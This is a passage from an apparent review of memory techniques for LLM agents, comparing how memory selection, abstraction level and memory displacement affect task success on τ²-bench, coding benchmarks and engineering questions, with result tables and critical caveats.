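The skill of choosing memories can also carry over. In *MEMCOMPOSER*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model to select and order memories from ten candidates. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether the agent then completed its task, and kept the agent and its memories fixed. The tasks came from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company.

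These are the average success rates for an agent based on Qwen3-4B, over four trials of each of 100 test tasks:

| Choice of memories | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 33.5% |
| Most similar memories | 44.4% |
| The composer's prompt with an untrained model | 42.7% |
| Trained composer | 50.8% |

The untrained composer is a good control for computation because it also reads all ten candidates before each task. It did slightly worse than plain similarity, so the last few points came from the composer's training rather than the extra reading. Having similar memories at all accounted for most of the improvement, 10.9 of the 17.3 points.

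In that table, the training and test tasks come from the same three domains. Xie and colleagues report that the trained composer also works in domains it was not trained on, with other agents, and with other collections of memories. This supports a narrower claim than that lessons transfer between domains, because someone must still collect airline memories before a composer trained on shop memories can pick the useful ones.

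Training unexpectedly lowered the share of successes among the memories the composer chose for shop tasks, from 45.5% to 35.6%. One useful memory recorded a failed attempt that got a price difference wrong but showed how to carry out an exchange. With that memory, the agent completed a new exchange in all four trials, having failed all four without a memory. The composer's ordering also raised success by an average of 6 points over four other orderings of the same memories.

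### Pooling lessons across coding benchmarks

The cleanest test of transferred content comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, who collected memories from six coding benchmarks. When they tested an agent on one benchmark, it could read only memories from the other five. The benchmarks ranged from programming puzzles to repairing large code projects and reproducing scientific results, and the memories came in four forms:

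- Traces hold every command and its output.
- Workflows hold a goal and the actions that achieved it.
- Summaries describe what happened and why the attempt succeeded or failed.
- Insights state a general lesson, without naming particular files.

The agent received the three most relevant memories before each task and had three attempts, with or without memories, so the extra attempts cannot explain the difference. The published rates imply 491 test tasks in all, which gives these totals for GPT-5-mini:

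| Memory | Tasks solved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 257 | |
| Traces | 262 | 5 |
| Workflows | 264 | 7 |
| Summaries | 268 | 11 |
| Insights | 275 | 18 |

Insights raised the score by 3.7 percentage points, which could be luck. If they changed the outcome on a fifth of the tasks, the 95% interval would run from a loss of about one task to a gain of 37. But insights also helped the two other models, by 13 and nine tasks, which makes luck less likely even though all three models attempted the same tasks. The largest percentage-point gain on any benchmark was 8.3 points on a set of 12 machine-learning problems, which amounts to one more problem solved.

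Kim and colleagues read the memories and concluded that the useful part was working practice, such as inspecting the code's structure before editing it and checking the result afterwards. The rules that TransHarness learned on one coding benchmark and carried to another fit this conclusion. On three of the benchmarks, agents using insights from elsewhere solved 187 tasks, slightly more than the 179 solved by a method that learned from the benchmark itself. However, the outside collection was more than four times as large, and its size may have made up for the difference in tasks.

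### Why some memories carry over

Kim and colleagues attribute the ranking of the four forms to how abstract they are, because general lessons apply more widely than records of particular tasks. Traces also lowered GPT-5-mini's score on two benchmarks, from 28 tasks to 24 on Terminal-Bench 2 and from eight to seven on the machine-learning problems. However, the researchers retrieved traces by comparing task descriptions, and retrieved the other forms by having the model write a short plan and searching with that. Some of the advantage of insights could therefore come from better retrieval.

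Dynamic Cheatsheet gives separate evidence against using raw records as memory. On the 60 recent AIME questions, Claude answered 18 correctly with an empty memory but 10 with the full history of earlier attempts in its input.

However, abstraction can't be the whole explanation. The Game of 24 program is a concrete memory, yet it works on every puzzle of its kind. Pasted examples failed on that puzzle but took GPT-4o to 100% on the equation task, probably because the equation examples already contained working code. For factual questions, raw records work better than lessons, as Yang and colleagues found with web pages. The form of a memory seems to matter less than whether it contains a method or fact that the new task needs. Abstract lessons do well on average because the next task is usually different from the last. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' theorem on retrieval, which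 proves a limit on memories that only store cases.

A sound lesson also has no effect if the solver model doesn't make the mistake that the lesson corrects. Seven of GPT-5-mini's 18 extra successes came from ReplicationBench, the test of reproducing scientific results, where it had solved only ten of 90 tasks. The same form of memory led to one extra success there for DeepSeek V3.2, which had started at 24, and none for Qwen3-Coder, which had started at 19. On a set of multi-language programming exercises, insights produced no gain for GPT-5-mini. The average gain depends on which benchmarks the test includes, as it did with Xu's harness that shortened long outputs.

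The solver model must also be able to use what it reads. Suzgun and colleagues found small or inconsistent gains for GPT-4o-mini, whose memory filled up with wrong or partial solutions. They also found minimal or inconsistent gains for o1 and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length. They attribute this to long-winded solutions that made poor notes. These reasoning models may also have needed the advice less. If so, results from 2024 models would overstate how much a memory helps current ones.

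### When new notes displace old ones

A memory can contain the right lesson and then lose it. Dong and colleagues followed one held-out engineering question, about how much steam condenses in an uninsulated pipe, through nine stages of an ExpeL run. The memory had room for 20 insights. The stream began with questions about heat and later moved on to electrical engineering:

| Tasks completed | Insights about heat | Answer |
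|---|---|---|
| 97 | 5 | Right |
| 194 | 6 | Wrong |
| 291 | 4 | Right |
| 388 | 3 | Right |
| 485 | 1 | Right |
| 582 | 0 | Wrong |
| 679 | 0 | Wrong |
| 776 | 0 | Wrong |
| 873 | 0 | Wrong |

Retrieval still worked. The agent received worked examples about steam, and they were even more similar to the question than before. Dong and colleagues conclude that the loss of the insights caused the errors. Their evidence here is one question, chosen as an illustration, and the model's answers vary from run to run. A direct test would put the deleted insights back into the final memory and ask the question again several times. Still, accuracy on all 96 held-out engineering questions also rose early and then fell back towards the score without a memory.

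Task order contributed to this. Because the questions were grouped by subject, insights from each new subject could replace those from the previous one, while a mixed stream might have kept some insights about heat. Dong and colleagues used one fixed order for each benchmark, so they can't say how much the results depend on the order.

A growing memory also uses many more tokens, even when it improves performance only a little. On Qwen3-8B, G-Memory used about 13 times as many tokens as the model alone, and Dynamic Cheatsheet used about 36 times as many.

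One remedy is to check each change before keeping it. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Recuris, which traces a failure to one part of the memory and proposes a repair. It keeps the repair only if the failed tasks now succeed and performance on a separate development set does not fall. On the shop tasks of τ²-bench, Recuris raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 72.4% to 87.9%.

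That gain comes from more than the stored lessons. Recuris also keeps a list of unfinished goals, checks the result of each action before marking a goal as done, and interrupts the agent before important actions to show it a relevant skill. These features could help an agent with no past experience, and the interruptions add model calls. The check on updates protects performance only on the kinds of task in the development set. For example, an insight about steam would remain in memory through a run of electrical questions only if that set still contained a question about heat.
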